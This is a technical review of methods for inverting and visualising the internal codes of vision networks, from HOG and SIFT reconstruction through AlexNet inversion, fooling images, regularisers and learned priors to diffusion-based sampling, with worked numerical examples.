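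*Reconstructing an image from its local descriptors*, by Weinzaepfel, Jégou and Pérez, recovers images from SIFT descriptors. For each described region of an unknown image, the method finds the most similar descriptor in a database of other photographs, pastes in the matching patch and blends the seams. It reconstructed buildings and lettering better than people and vegetation. SIFT contains no colour, so any colour in a reconstruction comes from the prior, which here is the database of photographs. A black-and-white picture was reconstructed in colour, and the dominant colour changed from one reconstruction to the next.

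Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues (2012), in *Inverting and Visualizing Features for Object Detection*, inverted HOG to find out why object detectors made strange mistakes, such as reporting a car in a picture of a lake. They first tried gradient descent on the squared code distance, estimating the derivatives numerically, and got poor results. Ridge regression, which predicts pixels from the code with a linear formula, gave blurred pictures because small shifts of an image leave its HOG code much the same, so the prediction is an average over all the shifted versions. Their best method learned roughly a thousand pairs of image patterns and their HOG counterparts. It then expressed a HOG code as a combination of a few HOG patterns and built the picture from the matching image patterns.

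Inverted in this way, the lake did look like a car. Vondrick and colleagues concluded that HOG itself caused such errors, and that more training data or a better learning algorithm would probably not fix them. However, their image patterns came from real photographs, which could have made the inversions look more like objects than the codes justified. Mahendran and Vedaldi later compared visualisations of HOG-based detectors and found that Vondrick's method produced stronger and straighter edges than theirs, for instance along a car's roof. They suggested the learned patterns as a possible reason.

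Mahendran and Vedaldi rebuilt HOG and SIFT as convolutional networks with hand-set filters, so that backpropagation could compute exact derivatives. The results were numerically indistinguishable from a standard implementation. On 100 ImageNet validation photographs, their average reconstruction error for HOG was 28.1%, against 66.2% for the paired-pattern method, which had become known as HOGgle. HOGgle took two to three seconds per image, while their method took a minute on the same processor. The comparison also somewhat favours their method, because it directly reduces the code distance, whereas HOGgle does not compute the HOG code of the picture it produces.

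Standard HOG assigns each edge entirely to the nearest of a fixed set of directions, whereas SIFT divides it between the two nearest. Giving HOG the SIFT rule made it much easier to invert, reducing the error from 28.1% to 10.7%. The nearest-direction rule discards some information about angles, but it also makes the search harder, because turning an edge slightly usually doesn't change the code. Part of the 28.1% may therefore come from the search getting stuck.

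### What the reconstruction error measures

To calculate these errors, Mahendran and Vedaldi divide the distance between the reconstruction's code and the target code by the average distance between the codes of two of the 100 test photographs. An error of 100% therefore means that the reconstruction's code is as far from the target as an unrelated photograph's code would be on average. Without some such scaling, the distance would be hard to interpret, because the codes of one layer may be thousands of times further apart than those of another.

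Comparing pixels instead would be a mistake, because inversion is meant to find images that differ from the photograph but have the same code. In the two-pixel example, (2, 2) is a perfect result, but it would fail a pixel-by-pixel comparison.

A good pixel match also doesn't ensure that people can recognise the picture. Vondrick and colleagues measured both for four inversion methods. Averaging the photographs that a detector confused with the target gave the best pixel match, with a mean correlation of 0.67, but people who saw those averages chose the right category out of 20 only 28% of the time. Inversions made with paired patterns had a mean correlation of 0.64, and people chose the right category 38% of the time.

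A low error shows that the search and the regularisers have done well, but not that the layer has kept much of the photograph. The photograph itself always has an error of zero, however little the layer retains. SIFT and the modified HOG had almost the same error, 10.9% and 10.7%, yet the SIFT reconstructions were far more detailed. To judge what a layer has kept, one has to look at what the images that match its output have in common.

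### AlexNet, layer by layer

Mahendran and Vedaldi then inverted every layer of AlexNet for the same 100 photographs, at three strengths of the total-variation penalty. They expected a deep, learned network to be much harder to invert than HOG and found that it was not. The average errors for the convolutional and fully connected layers were:

| AlexNet layer | λ_V = 0.5 | λ_V = 5 | λ_V = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
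| Convolution 1 | 10.0% | 20.2% | 40.8% |
| Convolution 2 | 12.4% | 20.0% | 39.7% |
| Convolution 3 | 14.5% | 14.4% | 25.6% |
| Convolution 4 | 14.9% | 13.3% | 23.3% |
| Convolution 5 | 12.6% | 15.4% | 25.7% |
| Fully connected 1 (fc6) | 12.4% | 14.2% | 18.6% |
| Fully connected 2 (fc7) | 12.8% | 15.4% | 17.1% |
| Fully connected 3 (fc8, class scores) | 5.3% | 5.9% | 8.5% |

Strong regularisation quadruples the error in the first layer but adds only about three percentage points in the last. A change to the two-pixel example suggests why. Suppose that the layer outputs both pixels separately, so the target code is (4, 0), and keep the smoothness penalty with λ = 0.5. The search now minimises (x₁ − 4)² + x₂² + 0.5(x₂ − x₁)², and the minimum is at (3, 1), which does not match the target code. Smoothing the image worsens the match when the layer's output preserves fine detail. The layer that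 computed only the sum had discarded that detail, so smoothing did not affect its match.

The class scores are also the easiest to match because they impose only 1,000 conditions on the image, whereas the first layer imposes about 290,000.

Mahendran and Vedaldi used the weak penalty for the early layers, the middle one from the second pooling step to the fourth convolution, and the strong one from the fifth convolution upwards. They chose partly by eye because they wanted pictures that were meaningful to a viewer, and they accepted a higher error for the late layers to get them.

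### What the pictures keep at each depth

The first few layers of AlexNet can be inverted almost exactly. Reconstructions from all the convolutional layers remain recognisable as the original photograph, though they get fuzzier with depth. Reconstructions from the fully connected layers instead contain parts similar but not identical to those in the photograph, arranged differently. In reconstructions of a flamingo from the second fully connected layer and from the class scores, the bird or its parts appeared several times, in various places and sizes.

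AlexNet gives nearly the same scores to one flamingo and to scattered flamingo parts. The late layers may still keep some information about position, because the search finds arrangements whose codes nearly match the original's, and some may match only to within an error of 8.5%.

More surprisingly, the 1,000 class scores still contain some information about the individual photograph, although the network was trained only to identify the category. Mahendran and Vedaldi also inverted the codes of an abstract pattern that belongs to none of the 1,000 categories, and distinctive features of the pattern survived in every layer.

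Mahendran and Vedaldi repeated the analysis in 2016 with two newer networks, VGG-M and the much deeper VGG-VD-16. The transition was more gradual in VGG-VD-16. Different reconstructions of a spoonbill from one of its last convolutional layers showed the bird's legs in different positions, which suggests that the layer is invariant to small changes of pose. In reconstructions from a fully connected layer, a monkey's eye was about 20% too large, and the patches of an abstract painting were about 70% too large. They also saw this bias towards large objects in the network's class images.

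### Inverting part of a code

The loss can also cover only part of the code. Mahendran and Vedaldi used this to see which area of the image affects a 5 by 5 block of positions. Pixels that do not affect the block receive no gradient from the loss term, so the regularisers flatten them to a blank, and the pixels that remain visible must affect the block.

In theory, the block covers an area r + 4s pixels wide and high, where r is the receptive field of one unit and s is the spacing between units. That is 27 pixels for AlexNet's first convolution, 83 for the second and 227 for the fifth, which is the full width of the image. The smaller areas in some reconstructions are plausible, because pixels at the edge of a receptive field have far fewer paths to the unit than pixels at its centre. But the regularisers also erase pixels with weak influence, so the reconstructions may make the area look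 smaller than it is.

AlexNet's early channels form two groups with no connections between them up to the end of the second layer's operations. Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted each group separately and got very different images. They found that one group mainly encoded colour and the other encoded sharper edges and brightness, although the training procedure did not specify this split.

### Accurate codes from unnatural images

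The left-hand column of the AlexNet table shows results for the weakest penalty. The class scores there match to within 5.3%, closer than at any other setting, but the images barely resemble anything natural. Strengthening the penalty produces recognisable objects and a slightly worse match. So the figures don't show the most accurate pre-images, and AlexNet gives nearly the same scores to a photograph and to an image that a person would take for coloured noise.

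Mahendran and Vedaldi defend using a prior because people apply these networks to natural images. They argue that training leaves a network's behaviour on other images essentially unspecified, and see little interest in studying it. This is a good reason to look for natural pre-images when studying what a layer retains of ordinary photographs. But unnatural pre-images are equally valid, and a viewer who sees only regularised pictures will underestimate how much images with the same code can differ. Experiments in which people judge such images address this directly.

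Researchers can sometimes check whether a feature of the inverted images comes from the prior. Many AlexNet inversions contained large green areas, although the total-variation penalty treats all three colour channels alike and so should not favour green. When Mahendran and Vedaldi gradually removed the prior, the rest of the picture turned to noise but the green remained. It also appeared in inversions of ten other photographs that had no green patches, and in inversions from a network trained to recognise places. They concluded that the green came from the networks rather than the prior, but did not explain why the networks produce it.

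### One framework for three kinds of picture

The 2016 paper places inversion and activation maximisation in a single framework and adds a third method. Mahendran and Vedaldi now minimise

R_α(x) + R_V(x) + C ℓ(Φ(x), Φ₀),

and change only the loss ℓ and the target Φ₀. The constant C multiplies the loss, so a small C means strong regularisation. They also put a hard limit on pixel values, added jitter (small random shifts of the image during the search) for the networks, and replaced the earlier momentum rule with one that adapts the step size for each pixel.

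For inversion, the loss ℓ is the normalised squared distance, as before. For activation maximisation, it is −⟨Φ(x), Φ₀⟩/Z, where ⟨Φ(x), Φ₀⟩ is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two codes and Z is a scaling constant. If Φ₀ is 1 for one unit and 0 for all others, this sum equals that unit's activation, so minimising the loss maximises the activation.

The third method, caricaturisation, uses the same loss with a different target, Φ₀ = max(0, Φ(x₀)), and starts from the photograph x₀ instead of noise. If three units have activations of 3, 1 and −2 for the photograph, the target is (3, 1, 0), and the search raises 3a₁ + a₂, where a₁ and a₂ are the first two units' activations. Features the layer already responds to in the photograph become more pronounced, roughly in proportion to the response.

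Without regularisers, the three methods work differently on the layer that adds two pixels. Inversion looks for any image whose pixels sum to 4. Activation maximisation raises the sum until the pixels reach their limit. Caricaturisation starts at (4, 0) and brightens both pixels equally, moving through (5, 1) and (6, 2).

In caricatures of a photograph of a red fox, the first layers of VGG-M only made the colours more saturated. The second convolution brought out long lines, the fourth round shapes and the fifth the fox's head. The fully connected layers added several extra fox heads to the background. Mahendran and Vedaldi credit the idea to Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015), whose Google blog post *Inceptionism* made such pictures famous under the name DeepDream. A caricature shows which combination of patterns a layer responds to in one image. It does not show what the layer has discarded,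 because the search starts from the photograph, which already contains those details.

### Checking the inversions

The 2016 error is the squared distance divided by the squared size of the target code, so the figures are not comparable with those of 2014. On this measure, the error for HOG is 36.6%, against 60.1% for HOGgle. The ranking is the same as in 2014, but the gap is narrower.

Mahendran and Vedaldi also tested whether reconstructions of the same photograph differ because of invariances in the representation or because some searches failed. For each of 24 photographs, they ran 24 searches, each starting from a different noise image. If some runs had got stuck, their errors would have been much higher than the others'. Except at the strongest regularisation (C = 1), the errors of the 24 runs had a standard deviation of about 0.02 or less, so the pictures differed but matched the code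 about equally well. This supports the invariance explanation for most layers. The test is less conclusive for the deepest layers, where they preferred C = 1 and the errors varied more.

They therefore added a second test, feeding the reconstructions back into the network to see whether it assigned them to the same categories as the original photographs. With a suitable C for each layer, more than 80% kept their label in most cases. That is far above chance for 1,000 categories, and it held even for odd-looking reconstructions from deep layers. The test is still coarse, since very different images can share a label.

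Thirteen people unfamiliar with this line of research compared reconstructions of 25 photographs from four AlexNet layers. For each comparison, they saw two versions of one reconstruction, made with different strengths of regularisation (none, weak or strong), and picked the one whose content was easier to understand. They preferred at least some regularisation at every layer, and strong regularisation for the deepest. They could not judge which pictures represented the code more faithfully, and in the 2014 class-score reconstructions the more readable pictures were less accurate.

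### Inverting a damaged code

Researchers still use the basic method. *Hypersolid* (2026) inspects a new image encoder by optimising an image to match a target code, with a total-variation penalty and random shifts. The image starts at 28 by 28 pixels and is enlarged in stages to 224 by 224.

Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Readout Representation*, investigated how far one can move a code from its original value and still recover the same image. They added random noise of increasing strength to the codes of 64 ImageNet photographs, then inverted the damaged codes. They measured damage as one minus the correlation between the original and damaged codes, so 0 means no damage and 1 means no remaining correlation. An image counted as recovered if its pixels stayed within 0.1 of the original on the same scale.

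For the convolutional network VGG19, the average damage that still allowed recovery was 0.81 in the first layer, 0.73 at the start of the third block of layers, 0.40 in the fourth and 0.11 in the fifth. Early codes are highly redundant. For a 224 × 224 image, the first layer computes 64 × 224 × 224, or about 3.2 million, numbers from 150,528 pixel values. No image can reproduce most of the random changes to so many numbers, so the search settles on the image that fits best overall, which is close to the original. By the fifth block there are only about 100,000 numbers, and recovery withstands much less damage. Onoo and colleagues likewise found that layers with more numbers tolerated more damage, though the relation weakened in the higher layers.

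Onoo and colleagues generated their images with an untrained network whose structure favours smooth, natural-looking pictures, and this prior might have repaired the images by itself. To measure its contribution, they damaged the pixels directly and let the same generator restore them, with no vision network involved. It tolerated damage of only 0.32, so it cannot account for the 0.81 and 0.73 of the earlier layers. For the vision transformer CLIP, the method was unstable and often returned a picture of a single colour.

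Comparing several priors on the same code is another way to separate their contributions. *Beyond Hierarchical Alignment* (2026) does this for codes predicted from recorded brain activity, matching each code first by optimising the pixels directly, then with an untrained generator, and then with a diffusion model trained on photographs.

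## Regularisers and learned priors that keep the images natural

Without a regulariser, activation maximisation usually produces an image that excites the unit but looks like coloured static. As in inversion, a natural-image prior makes the images readable, but part of what they show then comes from the prior. Priors differ greatly in how much they contribute, and there are ways to check this.

### Fooling images

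Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, produced images that people could not recognise but that networks classified with near-certainty. They had hoped for recognisable images, and called these ones "fooling images". Their main method was an evolutionary search, which needs no gradient. The search keeps the best image found so far for each category. In every round it picks one of these images at random, alters it slightly and runs it through the network. If the altered image has a higher probability for some category than that category's current best, it replaces that image.

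The results depended on how the program stored an image. In one version, each pixel started as random noise and changed independently. The images looked like static, but the median confidence of networks trained on handwritten digits reached 99.99% within 200 generations. AlexNet was harder to fool this way, with a median confidence of 21.59% after 20,000 generations, though the images for 45 of the 1,000 categories reached 99% or more. In the other version, a small network computed each pixel's colour from its coordinates, which favours symmetry and repetition. AlexNet's median confidence on these images reached 88.11% after 5,000 generations, similar to its confidence on real photographs.

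Many of the patterned images contained features of their category. The "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to training, which only requires a classifier to separate the categories. The region of image space that it assigns to "baseball" can therefore be far larger than the part that photographs of baseballs occupy, and an image deep inside that region gets high confidence even if it looks little like a photograph.

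Fooling images can work on more than one network. About 64% of the images evolved for one ImageNet network got the same top label from a second network that differed only in its random starting weights. Between AlexNet and GoogLeNet (another name for InceptionV1), the share was about a fifth. Nguyen and colleagues also retrained networks with the fooling images as an extra category. Fifteen rounds of this did not make the digit networks harder to fool. For ImageNet, the network's median confidence in newly evolved images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable drawings, made with the same kind of image-generating program, into the extra category, apparently because it had learned to recognise the drawing style.

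Gradient ascent on the class probability also produced mostly unrecognisable images, which the network classified with 99.99% confidence. Like unnatural pre-images, these images correctly solve the optimisation problem but are a poor guide to how the network responds to photographs.

### Why the gradient favours fine patterns

The large regions around each category explain why unnatural solutions exist, but not why gradient ascent finds ones full of fine grain. *Feature Visualization* attributes the grain partly to layers sampling their input at intervals. In a row of pixels covered by three-pixel-wide windows starting every two pixels, every second pixel falls under two windows and the others fall under one. If all the weights are equal, the gradient along the row runs 2, 1, 2, 1, and following it adds fine stripes to the image. In two dimensions, this produces a checkerboard.

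Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, suggest another cause of the noise. In photographs, broad changes of brightness are much stronger than fine ones. The five first-layer edge filters tuned to the broadest patterns had an average activation of 90, against 5.4 for the five tuned to the finest. A second-layer unit that combines both kinds may therefore need weights about 17 times larger on the fine filters to keep their signal from being lost. Backpropagation multiplies by the same weights, so the gradient for the fine patterns would also be about 17 times larger. Yosinski and colleagues call this explanation tentative, and Olah and colleagues also say they do not fully understand the noise.

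### Blurring and clipping

Yosinski and colleagues alternate each gradient step with an operation r that makes the image slightly more regular:

x ← r(x + η ∂a/∂x),

where η is the step size. This is more flexible than subtracting a penalty, because r can be any operation, including ones that are not the gradient of anything. One of their operations is the fading of the image that the L2 penalty also produces. Another is a slight blur, which they apply every fourth step to save time. Blurring removes static but also softens real edges, much as total variation with β = 2 does.

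Yosinski and colleagues' other two operations reduce clutter by setting the weakest pixels to zero. Almost every pixel has some small effect on the unit, so the search fills the whole image with faint patterns even if one object accounts for most of the activation. One operation removes the dimmest pixels, and the other removes those with the smallest estimated contribution, which is the pixel's value times its gradient, summed over the three colours. This sum approximates how much the activation would change if the pixel were zero.

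"Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization" tested 300 random combinations of regulariser settings and kept four that produced recognisable images in different styles. For the "gorilla" unit, some combinations gave dense patterns and others only sparse outlines. The unit was the same each time, so these differences must come from the regularisers and, to a lesser extent, the random starts. Features that appear under all four combinations are more likely to come from the network.

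Another check is to compare the size of the structures in an image with the distance over which the regulariser acts. A blur only relates pixels to their close neighbours, so it can't arrange legs around a body, yet some of the beetles in these pictures had a coherent structure more than 100 pixels across. Yosinski and colleagues concluded that a classifier's weights contain a good deal of information about how whole objects look, even though the classifier is trained only to tell them apart.

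### Shifting the image during the search

Jitter shifts the image at random before each gradient step and shifts it back afterwards. The technique became popular through the DeepDream code, whose release Google Research announced in *DeepDream*. In the copy of that code in Jovian's *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*, the image shifts by up to 32 pixels in each direction, and pixels that leave on one side re-enter on the other.

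In the row of pixels with the gradient 2, 1, 2, 1, shifting the image by one pixel means the same image pixels receive 1, 2, 1, 2. Over many steps, each pixel gets 1.5 on average, and the stripe disappears. More generally, a pattern can only build up if it excites the unit at many slightly different positions, which static rarely does.

*Feature Visualization* extends the idea to other small changes. Each step shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and shifts it again by up to 8 pixels. These transformations assume only that what the unit responds to should survive small changes, and they add no information about what dogs or even edges look like. However, they hide any real dependence on exact position or angle. One can check for this by shifting or rotating the finished image step by step and recording how the activation changes.

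### Searching over waves instead of pixels

Any image can be written as a sum of waves, from gradual changes across the whole picture to sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. The Fourier transform computes each wave's magnitude (its strength) and phase (where its crests fall). Olah and colleagues let the search adjust the waves instead of the pixels, and scale them so that the broad waves, which are strong in natural images, change more easily. They also separate the colours, using the correlations between red, green and blue in the training photographs.

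Let c be the coefficient of one wave in the image, and write c = wz, where z is the number that the search adjusts and w is a fixed factor, larger for broad waves. By the chain rule, ∂a/∂z = w ∂a/∂c. A plain gradient step of size ε in z therefore changes c by

Δc = ε w² ∂a/∂c.

Suppose w is 10 for a broad wave and 1 for a fine one. Even if the gradient for the fine wave is 17 times larger, the step changes the broad wave about six times as much as the fine one, since 10²/17 ≈ 5.9.

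This rescaling leaves the set of optima unchanged, because no w is zero, so every image can still be reached and ∂a/∂z is zero exactly where ∂a/∂c is. But it changes the path, so it can change which local optimum the search approaches and how close it gets before it stops, after 2,560 steps in this recipe. Olah and colleagues could not decide whether the method only speeds up the search or also acts as a regulariser. Searches kept improving when they ran for much longer, which suggests that they had not yet reached an optimum. On the other hand, the rescaling reduced fine noise even with all other regularisers off. The distinction matters little for a search that stops early, because the starting point and the path help determine the image, and the rescaling therefore works as a prior. Running the search ten times longer, or with different factors w, would show which parts of the image depend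 on the rescaling.

Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, found that the recipe breaks down on newer networks. They used it to make images for all 1,000 categories of a vision transformer and averaged their magnitudes. The images contained far more fine detail than photographs do, a problem that Fel and colleagues had not seen in older networks such as VGG. Their own method, MACO, takes the magnitudes out of the search altogether. It sets each one to its average r over the ImageNet photographs and adjusts only the phases φ:

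x = F⁻¹(r e^{iφ}),

where F⁻¹ turns the waves back into an image. Psychophysical experiments motivated this choice, because they had shown that people recognise objects mainly by phase. MACO needs no penalty weight and only two random changes per step, a crop and some added noise. It also fixes the norm of the image, as Erhan and colleagues did in 2009, because the magnitudes together determine the norm.

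MACO's prior makes an unusually clear contribution to the picture, because it sets the same amount of every wave for every unit, and these average magnitudes hold no information about where anything is. Any object in the picture therefore comes from the phases, which the network's gradients shaped. But the method can't show that a unit prefers unusually fine or smooth images. A lone object on a plain background would also need less fine detail than the average photograph, so the surplus may have to go somewhere in the picture, which could be one source of clutter. To reduce clutter, Fel and colleagues average the size of the gradients over the whole search and make the areas with small gradients transparent.

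### Searching inside a generator

A learned prior replaces simple regularisers with a model trained on photographs. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced an influential version in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016). Their generator G is a network that turns a short list of numbers z into an image. The search adjusts z to raise a(G(z)), the neuron's activation on that image, by passing the gradient back through the network under study and then through G. The search can only reach images that G can produce, and G cannot easily produce static because it learned to make photographs.

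These pictures look much more realistic than those from hand-made regularisers, but the prior may contribute most of their content. For example, a generator trained on photographs will hardly ever draw a beak alone, so the picture for a unit that responds only to beaks will show a whole bird, making it look as if the unit detects birds. Dataset examples have the same problem, and *Feature Visualization* notes that searching with a strong enough learned prior becomes similar to searching the dataset. Fel and colleagues consider it impossible to separate the prior's contribution from the network's, and left such methods out of their benchmark. These methods would have scored well on realism regardless of the network under study.

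"Impossible" seems too strong to me in general, because one can alter the image and measure the activation again. In this example, covering everything except the beak would expose the error. Another check is to repeat the search with a generator trained on different photographs and see what stays the same. Neither check recovers anything the generator cannot produce.

### Statistics stored in the network

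Information about real photographs can also come from the network under study. Many convolutional networks use batch normalisation, which rescales each channel by the mean and variance of its activations, and they store running averages of both during training. DeepInversion, published by Hongxu Yin and colleagues in 2020, penalises the difference between these stored values and the mean and variance that a batch of synthetic images produces. A fooling image that drives a channel to ten times its usual mean therefore gets a large penalty. The method uses no second network, so another model's biases cannot affect the images. However, the prior is fairly coarse, because it uses only two numbers per channel and very different sets of activations can share a mean and variance.

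Vision transformers normally have no batch normalisation and so no stored values to match. *Sparse Model Inversion* (Hu, Wei and colleagues, 2024) and *Patch Rebirth* (Heo and Choi, 2025) drop that term and combine the classification loss with a total-variation penalty. Both papers aim to produce substitute training data for when the original photographs are unavailable. They judge the images mainly by how well they work for training or compressing a network, and only secondarily by how they look.

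With such a weak prior, researchers can trace surprising content to the network. Hu and colleagues found a gardener behind a sunflower, and mountains and a lake behind a bird, which they attribute to accidental correlations the network had learned from its training photographs. Similarly, in 2015, Mordvintsev and colleagues' images of dumbbells included a muscular arm. A penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels cannot produce an arm, so the arm must come from the classifier. If a generator had produced the same picture, nobody could tell whether the arm came from the classifier or the generator, because the generator's training photographs probably included arms too.

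Empty areas are harder to interpret than surprising objects. Hu and colleagues measured how much different image patches lowered the classification loss. The patches they identified as foreground brought it from 10.78 to 0.12, and the background patches only to 10.69, so their method drops background patches early to save time. Heo and Choi instead continued the search on only the patches that had shown nothing recognisable, and in their example a bee appeared there too. An area can therefore stay blank because the search has already reached its target elsewhere, not necessarily because the network ignores that area.

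### Matching the activations of real photographs

Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, object that a mean and a variance oversimplify how activations are distributed. Their method searches for an image whose activations in several layers are distributed like those of a set of real reference images, rather than one that maximises an activation. It compares the full distribution of activations in each channel.

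VITAL compares activations by sorting them. Suppose a channel has activations of 5, 9, 7 and 8 at four positions of the synthetic image, and 6, 0, 1 and 0 in a reference photograph. VITAL sorts the reference values into 0, 0, 1, 6 and assigns them, from smallest to largest, to the synthetic image's positions in order of increasing activation. The targets for the four positions are then 0, 6, 0 and 1. The loss is the mean squared difference, (25 + 9 + 49 + 49)/4 = 33, and lowering it leaves one strong response where there were four, which is how VITAL suppresses repeated patterns. The photograph determines how many strong responses there should be, but not where they go. With several references, VITAL first averages their sorted values.

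VITAL's reference images are random photographs of the category for a class unit, and the image patches that activate the unit most for an inner unit. These patches may also contain background such as grass or sky, which matching would copy into the synthesised image. VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by a relevance score, computed with an attribution method, that estimates how much the activation contributes to the unit. Total variation and L2 penalties remove the remaining noise.

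Görgün and colleagues tested whether the finished class images were recognisable to the network itself and to CLIP, a separate model trained on images with captions. These are the results for ResNet50, a widely used convolutional network:

| Images | ResNet50 picks the intended class | CLIP picks the intended class |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier method of 2017 | 21.3% | 6.7% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% |
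| DeepInversion | 100% | 29.9% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| Real photographs | – | 69.1% |

The Fourier method and MACO have low figures in the middle column even though both maximise the class score directly. Görgün and colleagues attribute this to irrelevant features that raise other scores even more. People also understood the VITAL images better. In a study with 58 participants, free descriptions of these images came closer to the correct class name than descriptions of the other methods' images.

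VITAL's picture of a class unit comes largely from the prior. The category's label selects the photographs, and the basic loss compares only earlier layers, so it does not include the class score. If the last-layer weights of "zebra" and "piano" were swapped, the search for "zebra" would still produce a zebra, because the picture reflects how the earlier layers respond to photographs of zebras. The 99.9% in the table therefore matters, as it confirms afterwards that the picture also leads to the intended class. Pictures of inner units depend more directly on the unit, since its own activations select the patches and the relevance scores depend on it, but they still inherit the weaknesses of dataset examples.

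### Sampling from a tilted distribution

All these methods balance activation against naturalness, mostly by trial and error. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) formalise this balance in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*. Let p(x) be the probability of an image x among natural images and s(x) the activation of interest. They look for a distribution q over images that is as close as possible to p while keeping its average activation at or above a level m. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log(q(x)/p(x)), which is zero if q and p are the same.

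The solution takes one step. Using a multiplier β for the condition on the average activation and ν for the condition that the probabilities sum to 1, setting the derivative with respect to q(x) to zero gives

log(q(x)/p(x)) + 1 − βs(x) + ν = 0,

and therefore

q(x) = p(x) exp(βs(x)) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. A higher target m corresponds to a higher β. At β = 0 the result is simply p, and as β grows the activation counts for more.

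Suppose there are only three images. Image A is common and does not excite the unit, B is less common and excites it well, and C is rare and excites it most.

| Image | p | s | q at β = 1 | q at β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.09 | 2 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| C | 0.01 | 3 | 0.11 | 0.69 |

At β = 1, for instance, B has weight 0.09 × e² ≈ 0.67 and the three weights sum to about 1.77, so B's share is 0.67 / 1.77 ≈ 0.38.

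A regularised search returns only the image with the highest p(x) exp(βs(x)). That is A for any β below about 1.15, B up to about 2.20, and C above that. At β = 1 it returns A, which does not excite the unit at all, although nearly half of the samples from q would be B or C. At β = 3 it returns C, although 31% of the samples would be B. In high dimensions, the best-scoring image can also be quite unlike a typical one. If each of an image's 150,528 values varied independently around grey in a bell curve, the most probable image would be plain grey, but practically every sample would be static. Zhou and colleagues see this mismatch as a basic flaw of visualising a feature with a single optimum.

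Zhou and colleagues also criticise dataset examples. Showing images above a fixed activation amounts to cutting off p at a threshold. With a threshold just below 2, the sample is 90% B and 10% C, and with one just above 2 it is all C, so a tiny change in the threshold replaces most of the sample. Strong activations are usually rare, so most images above a threshold only just exceed it. Zhou and colleagues also prove that tilting never diverges more from p than a cut-off with the same average activation. The mixture of 90% B and 10% C has an average activation of 2.1 and a divergence from p of 2.30. Tilting reaches the same average at β ≈ 1.84, with probabilities of 0.13, 0.51 and 0.36 and a divergence of 1.92.

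This is a good argument against showing only the top nine images, but a weaker one against using real images, because sampling dataset images with weights proportional to exp(βs(x)) gives an approximate sample from q without a generative model. Zhou and colleagues reply that at high β a few images take nearly all the weight. That is true, but high β also corresponds to activation levels where real photographs are scarce and a generative model has to extrapolate the most.

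Their own method uses a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in many small steps. At each step, the model predicts the clean image x̂₀ from the current noisy one. The method takes the usual denoising step, then moves the noisy image slightly along the gradient of βs(x̂₀). The resulting images are approximate samples from q, with the diffusion model used as an approximation of p. The method is slower than ordinary activation maximisation and needs more memory.

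Zhou and colleagues tested this on a convolutional version of DINOv3, a vision network that Meta released in 2025. Their targets were 100 features learned by a variant of a sparse autoencoder. They compared the method with MACO and with DiffExplainer, which adjusts the text prompt of a diffusion model until its images excite the target. They tuned all three methods so that their images excited each target about as strongly as the four ImageNet images that excited it most. Guided diffusion scored highest on both automatic measures of image quality. Its lead was clear on one (0.58, against 0.42 for MACO and 0.33 for DiffExplainer), but on the other it beat DiffExplainer only slightly (6.78 against 6.75). Four people who did not know which method had made the images rated how clearly each set of four conveyed a common concept, from 1 to 4. The average ratings were 2.92 for guided diffusion,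 1.95 for DiffExplainer and 1.92 for MACO.

A diffusion model makes images look good whatever the feature is, so the quality scores are weak evidence about the feature. The ratings are more relevant, but they measure how clear the common concept was, not whether it was the right one. The raters' descriptions also agreed only slightly more than for the other methods, with a variance of 0.25 against 0.26 and 0.29. The ratings did not include dataset examples, which are the easiest alternative to produce.

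In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues also steered the images towards a fixed text prompt, using CLIP to measure the match, while keeping the feature's activation between about 16 and 18. As the match score rose from 4 to 41, the images became quite different. The researchers present this as a warning against mixing outside goals into a visualisation. It also shows that very different images can excite one feature about equally, in which case whatever else guides the search, including the diffusion model, strongly influences the content.

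Varying β directly tests the diffusion model's influence on the images. At β = 0, the samples come from the diffusion model alone. If 30% of them contain grass, and 30% still do at high β, the grass is no evidence about the feature. If the share of heart shapes rises from almost nothing to 80%, the feature is responsible for the increase. This test cannot reveal anything to which the diffusion model gives almost no probability, such as fooling images. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a natural-image prior may miss unnatural patterns that matter to the network.

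## Choosing what to visualise: neurons, channels, directions and learned features

The target of the search determines which part of the network a synthesised image describes, while regularisers and priors affect how the image looks. The simplest target is a single unit, which many researchers call a neuron. But some units respond to several unrelated things, and some things the network recognises have no dedicated unit, so researchers increasingly target combinations of units.

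### One search, several targets

*Feature Visualization* lists the main options. The search works the same way for all of them, and only the quantity that it raises changes.

| Target | Quantity to raise |
|---|---|
| One unit | its activation at a single position |
| Channel | the average of its activations over all positions |
| Class | the class score before the softmax |
| Whole layer | the sum of the squares of all its activations |
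| Direction v | v · Φ(x), the inner product of v with the code |

A unit at one position depends only on the pixels inside its receptive field, so maximising its activation produces a pattern in one part of the image. Maximising the channel's average activation favours that pattern at every position, so it usually repeats across the image.

DeepDream maximises the whole-layer objective, Σaᵢ². Its gradient is Σ2aᵢ ∂aᵢ/∂x, so each unit influences the image in proportion to its current activation. A unit with activation 6 has three times the weight of a unit with activation 2, and whatever the layer already responds to gets stronger. Mahendran and Vedaldi's caricatures work similarly, except that their weights stay fixed at the original photograph's activations.

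A direction is a list of weights, usually one per channel, and its inner product with the code is the weighted sum Σvᵢaᵢ. A single channel is a direction with one weight of 1 and the rest 0. In *Feature Visualization*, adding a "black and white" unit to a "mosaic" unit produced a black-and-white mosaic.

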